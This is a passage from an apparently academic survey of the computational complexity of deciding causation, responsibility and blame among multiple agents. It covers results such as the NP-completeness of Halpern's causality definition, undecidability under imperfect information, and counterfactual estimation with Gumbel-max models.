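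To answer the other three questions, the program has to generate every possible combination of choices from the relevant point on. Paul's case needs only five scenarios because most of his options depend on earlier ones, but each independent yes-or-no choice would double the number. Berreby and colleagues report no running times, and the modeller still writes all the rules by hand. They leave uncertainty, intentions, preemption, overdetermination and coalitions to future work. The richer theories can already describe the last three, but they come with no program for them.

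## How computation grows with time, agents and hidden information

The number of combinations grows even faster with several agents and more actions than it does in the program of Berreby and colleagues. If three agents have four actions each, they have 4³ = 64 joint actions at every step and 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories of ten steps. A computer that examined a billion histories per second would need about 36 years to examine them all.

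The numbers of coalitions and strategies also grow exponentially. Twenty agents can form 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million. An agent with four actions in each of 20 states has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², strategies that depend only on the current state. Three such agents have about 10³⁶ joint strategies.

A problem with a large count can still be easy. Suppose the three agents always see which of the 20 states they are in, and we want to know how they could have made harm least likely. Two histories that reach the same state at the same step have the same possible futures. A program can therefore start from the last step and work backwards, finding the best joint action for each state only once per step. That takes 10 × 20 × 64 = 12,800 evaluations instead of 10¹⁸. Complexity theorems show when a program can use a shortcut like this and when it probably or certainly can't. Most are completeness results,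 which show that a problem belongs to a certain class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

### Finding a cause

Even when the history is known, deciding whether an event was an actual cause requires a search. The Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold any set of other variables at their actual values, and with 30 other variables there are more than a billion such sets. Halpern (2015) proves in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete.

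His proof turns an arbitrary logical puzzle into a question about causes. Imagine a master switch that controls 30 lamps, all of them off because the switch is off. An alarm sounds if the switch is on and the pattern of lit lamps satisfies some complicated condition. To test whether the switch's being off was a cause of the alarm's silence, we turn the switch on and hold any lamps we choose at their actual value, which is off. The other lamps light up, so we can produce any pattern. The switch's being off was therefore a cause exactly when some pattern satisfies the condition. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

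This third version of the definition is the easiest to compute with. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us give other variables values they did not actually have. To avoid producing too many causes, they add a second test: the cause must still be enough for the outcome when we return various variables to their actual values. A program therefore has to find a change that passes every such test. Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for all y, …" make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" adds a level. Computer scientists generally believe that the levels are all different, but nobody has proved it.

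Halpern and Pearl made the 2005 change to deal with cases like that of A, who loaded a gun that nobody fired. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) show in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that this small change made causation harder to compute. Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event, and deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete when every variable has just two values. Under the 2005 definition, a cause may combine several events, so a program must also show that no smaller part of the combination would do. Restricting the variables to two values no longer makes the problem easier.

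Halpern's 2015 definition requires less computation than the two earlier definitions, but it also gives different answers. In one of his examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. A is a cause under all three definitions. B is not a cause under the 2015 definition, because A's 100 kg would have killed the fish anyway. Under the earlier definitions, B is a cause if A could have dumped, for example, 50 kg instead. A program that uses the earlier definitions therefore has to consider amounts that nobody dumped, and whether it counts B as a cause depends on which amounts the modeller thought A could have dumped. Halpern points out that B would typically be considered a contributing cause in law, and asks whether that should depend on what A could have dumped.

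Computing a degree of responsibility is not much harder than deciding causation. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that make the event decisive. A program can find k by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With 1,000 variables this takes about ten queries, each as hard as deciding causation. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* proves that, under the 2001 definition with two-valued variables, the problem is complete for the class that allows a logarithmic number of queries to an NP solver. It also identifies special cases that are much easier and practical to compute. The degree of blame averages responsibility over the situations an agent considers possible. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that a program computing it can make all its queries at once, because none depends on the answer to another.

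### Dividing responsibility exactly

Suppose many factories dump different loads into one river, and the fish die when the total reaches 15 kg. A coalition of factories has the value 1 if its loads add up to at least 15 kg and 0 otherwise. A factory's share under the Shapley value is then the fraction of all possible orderings of the factories in which its load raises the total from below 15 kg to at least 15 kg. This is a weighted voting game, and Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the exact shares in such games is a #P-complete counting problem.

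This hardness depends on the loads having many digits. If the loads are whole numbers of kilograms and the lethal dose is 15 kg, a program can keep a table that counts the groups of each size with each total below 15 kg, and update it one factory at a time. For 100 factories, the table has at most 1,500 entries. The calculation is even easier for the 100 fishermen because they are interchangeable. Only the size of a group matters, so the program needs 101 values instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

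### Responsibility for a gap in responsibility

Sequences of choices bring in more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Jiang and Naumov study agents who choose once each, in turn, and use a formula γ to describe which combinations of choices are acceptable. In the factory examples, γ is true when the fish live. Agent i is responsible in the ordinary sense if γ is false and

∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

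This means that, given the earlier agents' actual choices, there was a choice vᵢ that would have made γ true whatever the later agents chose. To check whether a set of rules ever leaves a responsibility gap, we have to test this condition for every combination of actual choices. The full test therefore has three blocks of quantifiers: for all, there is, for all.

An agent is second-order responsible if it could have avoided the gap. Avoiding it means that either γ is true or somebody is responsible, and "somebody is responsible" already contains a "there is" and a "for all". The full question is whether, for every combination of choices that kills the fish, some agent could have chosen so that, whatever the later agents did, either the fish would live or some agent could have chosen so that, whatever the agents after that one did, the fish would live. (A case also counts as closed if somebody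 is already responsible in the ordinary sense.) The question now has five quantifier blocks, and each further degree adds two.

Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether responsibility up to degree d closes the gap is complete for Πₖ, where k = 2d + 1. Πₖ is the level of the polynomial hierarchy for questions with k alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all". The problem is in Πₖ because it can be written with k such blocks. To prove that it is at least as hard as every other problem in Πₖ, they turn any question with k blocks into a set of rules for k agents and analyse the rules as a game. A Devil makes the odd-numbered choices and tries to violate γ, while a Moralist makes the even-numbered choices and tries to satisfy it.

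The degree needed depends on the case. Suppose factories A, B and C choose in that order, and dumping 15 kg is lethal. If each has 20 kg, closing the gap takes three degrees. C is responsible if only C dumps, B is second-order responsible if A holds back and B dumps, and A is third-order responsible if A dumps. If B and C have only 10 kg each, two degrees are enough, because there is a gap only when A dumps, and A could have prevented the gap by holding back.

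Jiang and Naumov's limit of n degrees for n agents is much lower than Shi's earlier limit for games in which agents may act several times. For ten agents with one yes-or-no choice each, Shi's result guarantees only that 1,023 degrees are enough.

### Planning with hidden information

Working backwards over 20 states is possible because everyone sees the current state. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best strategy in this case is P-complete, making it one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. They also proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state.

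Such an agent must base each decision on everything it has observed so far. If it receives one of two signals before each of ten actions, it may have to act after any of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences of signals. If it can choose among four actions each time, it has 4²⁰⁴⁶ strategies, a number with 1,232 digits. But the best action after one sequence of signals does not depend on what the agent would have done after another. A program can therefore examine one branch at a time and reuse the same memory, which is why the problem is in PSPACE.

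When two agents receive different signals, the branches can no longer be solved separately. A rescue crew's best action depends on what the other crew will do, which depends on signals the first crew has not seen. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint strategy is then NEXP-complete, even with only two agents and fewer steps than states. This rules out a polynomial-time method, whereas the PSPACE result would do so only if P and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved.

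The proof uses a tiling problem for two agents who cannot communicate with each other. The environment picks two squares of a grid at random and gives one position to each agent. Each agent then names a type of tile for its square. The agents lose a point if their answers break the tiling rules, for example by naming different tiles for the same square. They can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. In a grid of about a million by a million squares, giving the agents their positions takes only 80 steps, so a fairly short problem can require them to agree on about 10¹² answers.

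If a team's members had private information, this search is needed to measure the team's blame by how far the team fell short of the best it could have done.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats partial observation and decentralization as separate sources of computational difficulty that compound. Decentralization adds no difficulty if a communication channel makes every observation public, because the team can then plan as a single agent. Less complete communication may not help. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies restricted problems, such as those in which the agents' observations and the effects of their actions are independent. Their complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, but adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class it considered.

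Agents with different aims raise another difficulty. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium among agents that each want to avoid responsibility. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reports that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players who act once and whose payoffs are all written in a table. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. A correlated equilibrium, in which the players may follow a shared source of advice, takes only polynomial time to find.

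### What a coalition can guarantee

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express claims about guarantees, such as "the Board and the Governor together can ensure that the prisoner goes free". Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, who introduced the language, show in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that if everyone sees the state, checking a formula takes time proportional to its length times the number of transitions in the game. A transition is one joint action in one state, and its result. Their program marks states backwards from the goal, much as Shi's does in the clemency case.

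This method fails if agents can't tell some states apart, because they must then make the same choice in each of those states. For agents without memory, a program can instead guess a whole strategy and check it. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga report in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that this problem is complete for Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver.

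If the agents also remember what they have seen, the problem becomes undecidable. Alur and colleagues had announced this based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, and Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their proof turns any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game with three agents. Two of them work as a team to try to avoid an error state forever. The third agent's choices determine which part of the machine's tape the game follows.

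The two teammates can't always tell neighbouring parts of the tape apart, so they have to act the same way in both. They can avoid the error only if these linked actions correctly reproduce each step of the machine's calculation. The team therefore has a successful strategy if and only if the machine never halts, and no program can decide for every machine whether it halts.

The proof depends on unlimited time as well as memory and hidden information. If a game ends after a fixed number of steps, each agent has a finite number of strategies, and a program could in principle try them all. A program can therefore always decide whether a team could have prevented an accident within ten steps, although it may take far too long to do so.

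Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is also decidable for agents with memory if their observations are hierarchical, meaning that one can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as those below it. This would hold for a chain of command in which every report reaches all the higher ranks, but not for two drivers who each see something the other can't.

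### Proving general laws

Deciding whether a set of rules about responsibility is true in at least one model (satisfiability) is often harder than deciding whether a formula is true in a given model.

In the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT, satisfiability becomes harder to decide as agents and groups are added. Seeing to something in the deliberative version is close to active responsibility, because the agent's choice must guarantee something that was not bound to be true anyway. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) show in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that satisfiability without any reference to time is NP-complete for one agent and NEXP-complete for several. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that when formulas can also describe what groups see to, satisfiability is undecidable and no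 finite list of axioms captures the logic.

The difficulty arises because groups overlap. With n agents there are 2ⁿ groups, and what each group can see to constrains what the larger groups containing it can see to. Three agents are enough to make the problem undecidable. In a single finite model, however, a program can check whether a group saw to an outcome by going through the choices the others could have made.

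First-order theories have the same problem even without groups. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every finite set of first-order statements, whether another statement follows from them. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually confirm any conclusion that does follow, but it may run forever if the conclusion doesn't.

Regression in the situation calculus doesn't remove this problem, because answering the remaining question about the initial situation may still require first-order reasoning. If the modeller lists every object and every initial fact, the program only has to check the condition. With 1,000 factories and three nested quantifiers, that means checking at most a billion combinations, but the answer covers only those 1,000 factories. Showing that a regulation would leave no responsibility gap, however many factories there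 are, requires a proof.

### Why the results do not form one scale

These results measure difficulty relative to different inputs. Bulling and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is prime by trial division. Trial division is fast relative to the length of the input if we write the number as a row of strokes, but very slow if we write it in digits.

One way to represent a game is to list every transition. A game with 20 states and four actions for each agent has 20 × 4³ = 1,280 transitions if there are three agents, but about 2 × 10¹³ if there are 20. An algorithm that takes linear time in the number of transitions therefore takes exponential time in the number of agents. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (2013) notes that checking formulas of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) takes polynomial time only if the number of agents is fixed.

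The second way lists the states but replaces the table of transitions with short rules, such as "the car crashes if both drivers go". *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) proves that checking ATL is then complete for Δ₃ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given a solver for Σ₂ᴾ problems. The third way describes each agent separately and leaves the checking program to combine the descriptions. Checking ATL is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve it.

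The table shows the input beside each result. Problems in the classes D₁ᴾ and D₂ᴾ combine a question from a given level of the hierarchy with one from that level's opposite. One example is deciding whether a set of events passes the test for a cause and every smaller set fails it.

| Feature | Problem | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, 2001 definition | Is this event a cause? | Equations and context | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete with two-valued variables |
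| Cause, 2005 definition | Are these events together a cause? | Equations and context | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Cause, 2015 definition | Are these events together a cause? | Equations and context | D₁ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete for a single event |
| Division among agents | Exact Shapley value in a weighted vote | Weights and threshold, in digits | #P-complete |
| Higher-order responsibility | Do d degrees close the gap? | Formula for acceptable choices | Πₖ-complete, k = 2d + 1 |
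| Time, one agent | Best strategy | Table of states, actions and probabilities | P-complete |
| Time and partial observation | Best strategy | Same, with observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Time and separate observations | Best joint strategy | Same, for two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Coalitions, full information | Can they guarantee the outcome? | Every transition | P-complete |
| Coalitions, full information | Same | States and short rules | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
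| Coalitions, full information | Same | Each agent separately | EXPTIME-complete |
| Hidden information, no memory | Same | Every transition | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Hidden information, no memory | Same | States and short rules | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Hidden information, no memory | Same | Each agent separately | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden information and memory | Same, with unlimited time | Every transition | Undecidable |
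| STIT, one agent, no time | Can the formula be true? | Formula | NP-complete |
| STIT, several agents, no time | Same | Formula | NEXP-complete |
| STIT, groups | Same | Formula | Undecidable |
| First-order rules | Does the conclusion follow? | Axioms and conclusion | Undecidable |

The choice of input can even change which of two problems looks harder. For agents without memory, hidden information makes checking ATL harder if the input lists every transition, makes no difference if it uses short rules, and seems to make the problem easier if it describes each agent separately. Bulling and colleagues explain this by the number of strategies. Suppose ten agents have four private states and four actions each. Together they have 4¹⁰ states, about a million. An agent that sees everything can choose one of four actions in each of these, while an agent that sees only its own state has just 4⁴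 = 256 strategies. (They add that the comparison is not entirely fair, because a game with full information can sometimes have a much shorter description.)

Two results on higher-order responsibility also seem to conflict, because they assume different inputs. Shi can check for a gap in polynomial time when given the complete game tree. Jiang and Naumov take a formula as input and place the problem at a level of the hierarchy that rises with the degree. If 60 factories each decide once whether to dump, the tree has 2⁶⁰ final outcomes, but the formula may be only a few lines long.

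The linear-time circuit queries and the efficient model checking of Gladyshev and colleagues also rely on inputs that may be very large. Mu and Najib's PSPACE result looks worse, but it is for an input that lists neither the histories nor the coalitions.

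## Whether worst-case difficulty should limit the models

Someone who designs a self-driving car or investigates a crash has to decide how much these worst-case results count against a model of responsibility. Some researchers hold that an agent with little time needs moral notions it can compute, and they doubt that anyone can have a duty nobody could work out. Others reply that worst cases may be rare in practice, and that a definition can be correct even if nobody can always apply it.

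### Whether moral theories ask too much

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues in detail for taking tractability seriously. He matches three families of moral theory with computational problems. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, so its followers have to predict and compare outcomes. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, which its followers have to apply and justify. Virtue ethics concerns good character, which people develop through experience, so he treats it as a problem of learning.

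He first gives the consequentialist an oracle that instantly returns the value of any plan. Choosing the best of n single actions then takes n questions. But a plan may combine several actions, and its value may depend on their order. Four possible actions make 15 plans if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does. With ten actions, there are 1,023 plans if order doesn't matter and 9,864,100 if it does. Real agents have no oracle and must predict outcomes themselves, which is NP-hard in a large network of uncertain causes even if an approximate answer is enough.

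Following rules can take much less computation. Under a simple version of the golden rule, an agent only checks each action against its own preferences. However, a judge could then never send anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to be imprisoned. If the rule instead covered everyone's preferences, checking two actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people would take 80 billion steps, and the agent would have to know all those preferences. Stenseke also considers how to find the rules that would serve everyone best if everyone followed them. He models this as finding the best equilibrium of a game, which is NP-hard and hard to approximate.

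Learning has a different limit. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, every prediction method is wrong half the time on average. A moral learner therefore has to assume that new cases resemble old ones in some particular way, and someone has to justify that assumption.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that developers should aim for the best behaviour possible with limited resources. He is more cautious about people, because nobody knows what kind of computation, if any, human moral thinking involves. His Moral Tractability Thesis is that computational limits constrain human moral thinking too, so a theory meant to guide people should give them only problems they can solve. He also applies the thesis to responsibility. When someone acts wrongly, he thinks we should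 ask whether the situation demanded more time, memory or knowledge than they had. If it didn't, that is a reason to hold them responsible.

The conclusion about machines is right if "perfect" means correct on every possible input. But a machine could fail on some inputs and still be correct on every input it actually receives. Stenseke accepts that hardness matters little when inputs are sure to be small, and that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless even though it counts as tractable.

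The results also depend on how one formalises a moral theory. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), Reynolds placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel found in 2020 that a program can check a plan against two forms of deontology in linear time, while the same task for utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. It would be a mistake to reject a moral theory or a definition of blame because one formalisation of it is computationally hard.

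### The example of satisfiability

Belle points out that satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs solve many practical instances of it, some in real time. A formula with 300 yes-or-no variables has about 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, but a modern solver tries very few of them. Choosing values for a few variables often forces the values of many others. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and never repeats that combination.

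Hard formulas do exist. In 1992, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque studied random formulas with three variables in each condition. The hardest had about 4.3 conditions for each variable, and about half of those had a solution. Formulas with few conditions were easy because they had many solutions, and those with very many were easier than the hardest because contradictions appeared quickly.

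Under Halpern's 2015 definition, deciding whether a single event was a cause is a problem of the same kind, so one can translate it into a formula and give it to a solver. If the answer is yes, the solver also finds which variables to hold at their actual values, and anyone can check the result quickly. If the answer is no, the solver has to rule out every possible choice of variables, so clearing someone can take much longer than implicating them.

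The analogy is weaker for other parts of blame. A solver may be fast on most formulas, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in time, which is a bigger problem when a car is choosing an action than when a court is assigning blame. Some of the problems are also much harder than satisfiability. Finding the best joint strategy for agents with private information is NEXP-complete, and translating it into a formula may produce one of exponential length. The success of solvers is a good reason not to reject a definition just because it is NP-hard, but we can't infer from it whether a crash involving 20 drivers would be easy or hard to analyze.

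### A standard of judgement and a way of deciding

Consequentialists have long faced the similar objection that nobody can calculate all the effects of an act before choosing it. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick put forward their principle as a standard of right action and not strictly as a procedure for making decisions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes later theories, in the style of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton, that explicitly separate the two. Someone might do more good by keeping promises without calculating, even if acts are right because of their good results. On this view, the difficulty of finding the best act is an objection only to using the standard as a decision procedure.

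Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules while denying that rules help make acts right. Suppose a car follows the best braking rule that anyone could have given it, and in one unusual case it hits a cyclist who would have lived if the car had swerved. The car then did the wrong thing even though it followed the right procedure.

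The philosopher Holly Smith starts from her Usability Demand, which says that a moral theory is acceptable only if every agent can use it whenever they have a decision to make. She supplements the theory with a ranked list of simpler guides, such as "Do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances." In simple cases, the subjectively right act is the one recommended by the highest-ranked guide that the agent can use. A reviewer of her book *Making Morality Work* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people often can't tell which guides are best. The reviewer defends keeping a standard that people can't always apply and excusing those who fall short of it through ignorance.

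Either approach would excuse the car, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness does not explicitly allow for such an excuse. The formula treats the agent as having already worked out the result of every action in every setting the agent considers possible.

For example, suppose a car knows all the relevant facts and could make 1,000 different manoeuvres, exactly one of which would avoid a crash. It has time to simulate 100 of them, chosen at random, but it drives on instead. Driving on has δ = 1 compared with the safe manoeuvre, but δ = 0.1 compared with simulating 100 manoeuvres and making the best one, because that search would find the safe manoeuvre only one time in ten. A car that searched but missed the safe manoeuvre has δ = 0 on the second comparison.

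The second comparison seems fairer, and it requires no change to the formula. The modeller only has to list the procedures the agent could have carried out in the time available, instead of every movement that was physically possible. But this makes the model larger, because it has to describe the agent's computation as well as its actions.

If an agent is excused for not doing a calculation at the moment of choice, blame may also shift to someone who could have done it earlier. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, simulated agents that made 300 decisions in an environment with ten situations. Each action had a fixed value between −40 and 40, which the agent could discover only by trying the action. One program tried every action and then compared all the known values again at each decision. Another did the same at first, but then stored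 the best action for each situation as a rule. Both reached the best possible results, but the program with rules used a twentieth as many steps. A third program accepted any action with a positive value, which was faster than comparing everything but gave worse results.

If a manufacturer could have stored a good rule in advance, it can't excuse a crash by saying that the car had no time to compute a decision. But the experiment makes storing rules look easier than it is on a real road. The same ten situations recurred unchanged, and trying a harmful action only lowered the agent's score.

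### Approximate, restrict or pay

Belle suggests three responses to an ethical notion that is provably intractable. One can approximate it, restrict it to a fragment that a program can solve exactly, or, if the situation is serious enough, compute the exact answer however much computation it takes. He thinks the choice may depend on the application. For blame, the choice also affects who is likely to suffer from a mistake.

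Small errors in probabilities can make an innocent person look guilty. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments that each carry a 30 per cent risk of death, so the true δ is 0. If each estimate can be wrong by five percentage points, a program might put the risk at 35 per cent for the chosen treatment and 25 per cent for the other, which gives δ = 0.1. Errors in the other direction don't compensate, because the formula counts a negative difference as 0. The problem gets worse with more alternatives, because the formula takes the largest value across all of them, so one bad estimate is enough to make δ positive.

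Sampling the Shapley value has a milder fault. A program can average over random orders in which 100 fishermen could enter a room, rather than over every possible order. Saving the lake takes 91 of them, so in each order only the 91st to enter makes a difference. In 1,000 random orders each fisherman comes 91st about ten times, but a few come 91st fewer than five times and a few more than 15 times. The estimated shares of two fishermen could then differ by a factor of three, although they are equally to blame. With 100,000 orders the typical error falls to about 3 per cent of a share. If the program can compute the value of each group exactly, this method never blames someone who adds nothing to any group. By contrast, if Triantafyllou and Radanovic's search for causes stops too early, it can assign responsibility for an action that made no difference.

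Restricting the model can hide the option that an agent should have taken. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives an example with five users of a social network: two extremists, two moderates and a connector. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The table shows how good each choice looks to a moderator who considers a given number of steps. Higher numbers are better.

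| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector too, because most of the backlash comes later. The resulting loss, which Kanwal and colleagues call the regret, is about 0.32. The loss is the same if the moderator looks far ahead but uses a model that merges the extremists and the connector into one unit, because the moderator then has to treat all three alike.

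A judge might use these simplified models to assess a moderator who sanctioned all three. A judge looking two steps ahead would approve, and would blame a moderator who had spared the connector. The merged model leaves out the option of sparing only the connector, so a judge using it can't blame the moderator for not doing so. Regret is a useful measure of these errors, but calculating it requires the answer without any limits, so it works only for cases small enough to solve exactly. It also measures lost welfare, and a judge can be wrong about blame without any loss of welfare.

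Some restrictions are safer because they limit only the part of a problem that makes it hard. Suppose a method takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where k is the number of agents whose choices interact and n is the number of facts. With a million facts, it takes about a billion steps for ten such agents and about 10¹⁸ for 40. An investigator could use this method for a crash between three cars, however many facts there were about the road. Stenseke, discussing similar limits on causal networks, warns that real situations are not guaranteed to satisfy them.

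Computing an exact answer is more practical for judging an event afterwards than for choosing what to do beforehand, because an inquiry can take months. But extra time helps little when the number of combinations grows exponentially. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second can check every combination of 26 yes-or-no choices in a tenth of a second, but in 30 days, about 26 million times as long, it can handle only 51 choices.

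Hindsight helps more when it lets investigators look for causes in the one history that happened, without planning for every history that could have occurred. Narrowing the search this way doesn't help with measures that compare a team with its best joint strategy. An inquiry also has to avoid blaming a driver who had a tenth of a second to act for missing an option that a computer took a month to find.

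### What to measure

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would need to run the programs on realistic cases of growing size, such as crashes with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, and record running time and errors. Large cases are probably manageable if doubling the number of agents always multiplies the time by about eight, which means that time grows with the cube of the number, but not if each extra agent doubles the time. Researchers should count separately how often a program blames someone who is not responsible and how often it misses someone who is. An exhaustive search can provide the correct answers for small cases. For larger ones, researchers can build in known causes, but this tests only whether a program finds those causes, not whether it blames anyone wrongly.

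Few papers report such measurements. Triantafyllou and Radanovic's tests come closest, but they used card games, which have fixed rules and few players. Wang and Kwiatkowska timed the sums that a blame calculation needs, but not the blame calculation itself, and Hammond and Belle checked only blame queries with obvious answers. Stenseke and Balkenius did count steps, but always with ten situations, so their results don't show how the number of steps grows with the number of situations.

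## Where the knowledge in the models comes from

The card games in Triantafyllou and Radanovic's tests came with complete rules, so the program could start from a finished model. Somebody who investigates a crash or a death in hospital has to build the model first. If it covers several agents acting over time, it needs at least five kinds of information:

- how the world responds to each combination of actions in each state
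- which actions each agent could take
- what each agent knew when it acted
- how good or bad each outcome is
- how the other agents would have acted if events had gone differently

Suppose there are 100 states and each agent has four actions. With one agent, the model needs a probability distribution over the next state for each of the 400 state-action pairs. Each distribution has 99 free parameters, because its 100 probabilities must add up to 1, so the model has 39,600 free parameters in total. Three agents have 64 joint actions, which gives 6,400 distributions and 633,600 free parameters.

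The table adds the other kinds of information, on the assumption that each agent receives one of ten signals at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the state, and has its own view of how good each state is.

| Information | Numbers needed for one agent | Numbers needed for three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Response of the world | 39,600 | 633,600 |
| Available actions (yes or no) | 400 | 1,200 |
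| Probability of each signal | 900 | 2,700 |
| Value of each state | 100 | 300 |
| Behaviour of the others, if they use only their latest signal | 0 | 60 |
| Behaviour of the others, if they use their latest five signals | 0 | 600,000 |

If the two other agents remember just five signals, describing their behaviour takes almost as many numbers as describing how the world responds.

Observing each of the 6,400 combinations 100 times takes at least 640,000 steps. Even then, an estimate of a probability near 0.5 has a standard error of five percentage points. Real records are also very uneven, because agents avoid dangerous combinations. Two drivers seldom accelerate into the same junction together, so records contain little data on the combination that matters after a crash.

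### Why more data does not settle what would have happened

Unlimited data would allow arbitrarily accurate estimates of how the world responds to actions, but some questions about responsibility would still have no answer.

Suppose researchers give a drug to half of a very large group of patients, chosen at random, and half of the patients survive in each group. Let T be 1 if a patient gets the drug, and Y be 1 if the patient survives. Let U be a hidden fact about the patient that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Two causal models fit the results:

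Drug does nothing: Y = U

Drug saves some and kills others: Y = 1 if T = U, and 0 otherwise

Both models predict 50 per cent survival with the drug and 50 per cent without it. No trial can tell them apart, because nobody ever sees the same patient both with and without the drug. But they give different predictions about whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. She would still have died under the model in which the drug does nothing, but would have lived under the other.

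Courts ask this kind of question in malpractice cases, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's breach of the standard of care (Oberst and Sontag, 2019, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness avoids the problem because it depends only on the probability of death under each action. Withholding this drug therefore has δ = 0 in both models.

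If the drug works better, the data narrow the answer to a range. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients survive without the drug and 70 survive with it. At most 50 of those 70 would have survived anyway, so the drug would save at least 20 of the 50 who die without it, and it might save all 50. The probability that it would have saved a particular patient who died untreated is therefore between 0.4 and 1. We get a single number, 0.4, if we assume monotonicity, which means that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Oberst and Sontag describe assumptions of this kind as plausible but untestable. A doctor might defend monotonicity by explaining how the drug works in the body, but the trial can't confirm it.

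With more than two outcomes, the models can disagree in more ways. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be the possible states of a patient after treatment:

| | Recovers | Stays stable | Gets worse | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment given | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Other treatment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The patient stayed stable. One way to work out what would have happened under the other treatment is to divide a scale from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each outcome and as long as its probability, and use a random number between 0 and 1 to determine the outcome. Because the patient stayed stable, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. If the outcomes are in the order of the table, the same number under the other treatment falls in the stretch for getting worse, which implies that the patient would certainly have got worse. If the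 last two outcomes are swapped, it falls in the stretch for dying, which implies that the patient would certainly have died. Both versions match every probability in the table.

The first answer is odd, because the other treatment makes getting worse less likely and leaves staying stable as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition called counterfactual stability. The outcome may change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the outcome that occurred. They then propose Gumbel-max models, which always meet this condition. Each possible outcome i gets a score

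log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is its probability and gᵢ is a random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The outcome with the highest score occurs, and the shape of the distribution ensures that each outcome wins with exactly its own probability. To ask about another action, one keeps the random numbers that fit what happened, puts in the new probabilities and looks for the new winner. In this example, the patient would have stayed stable with probability 0.77 and died with probability 0.23.

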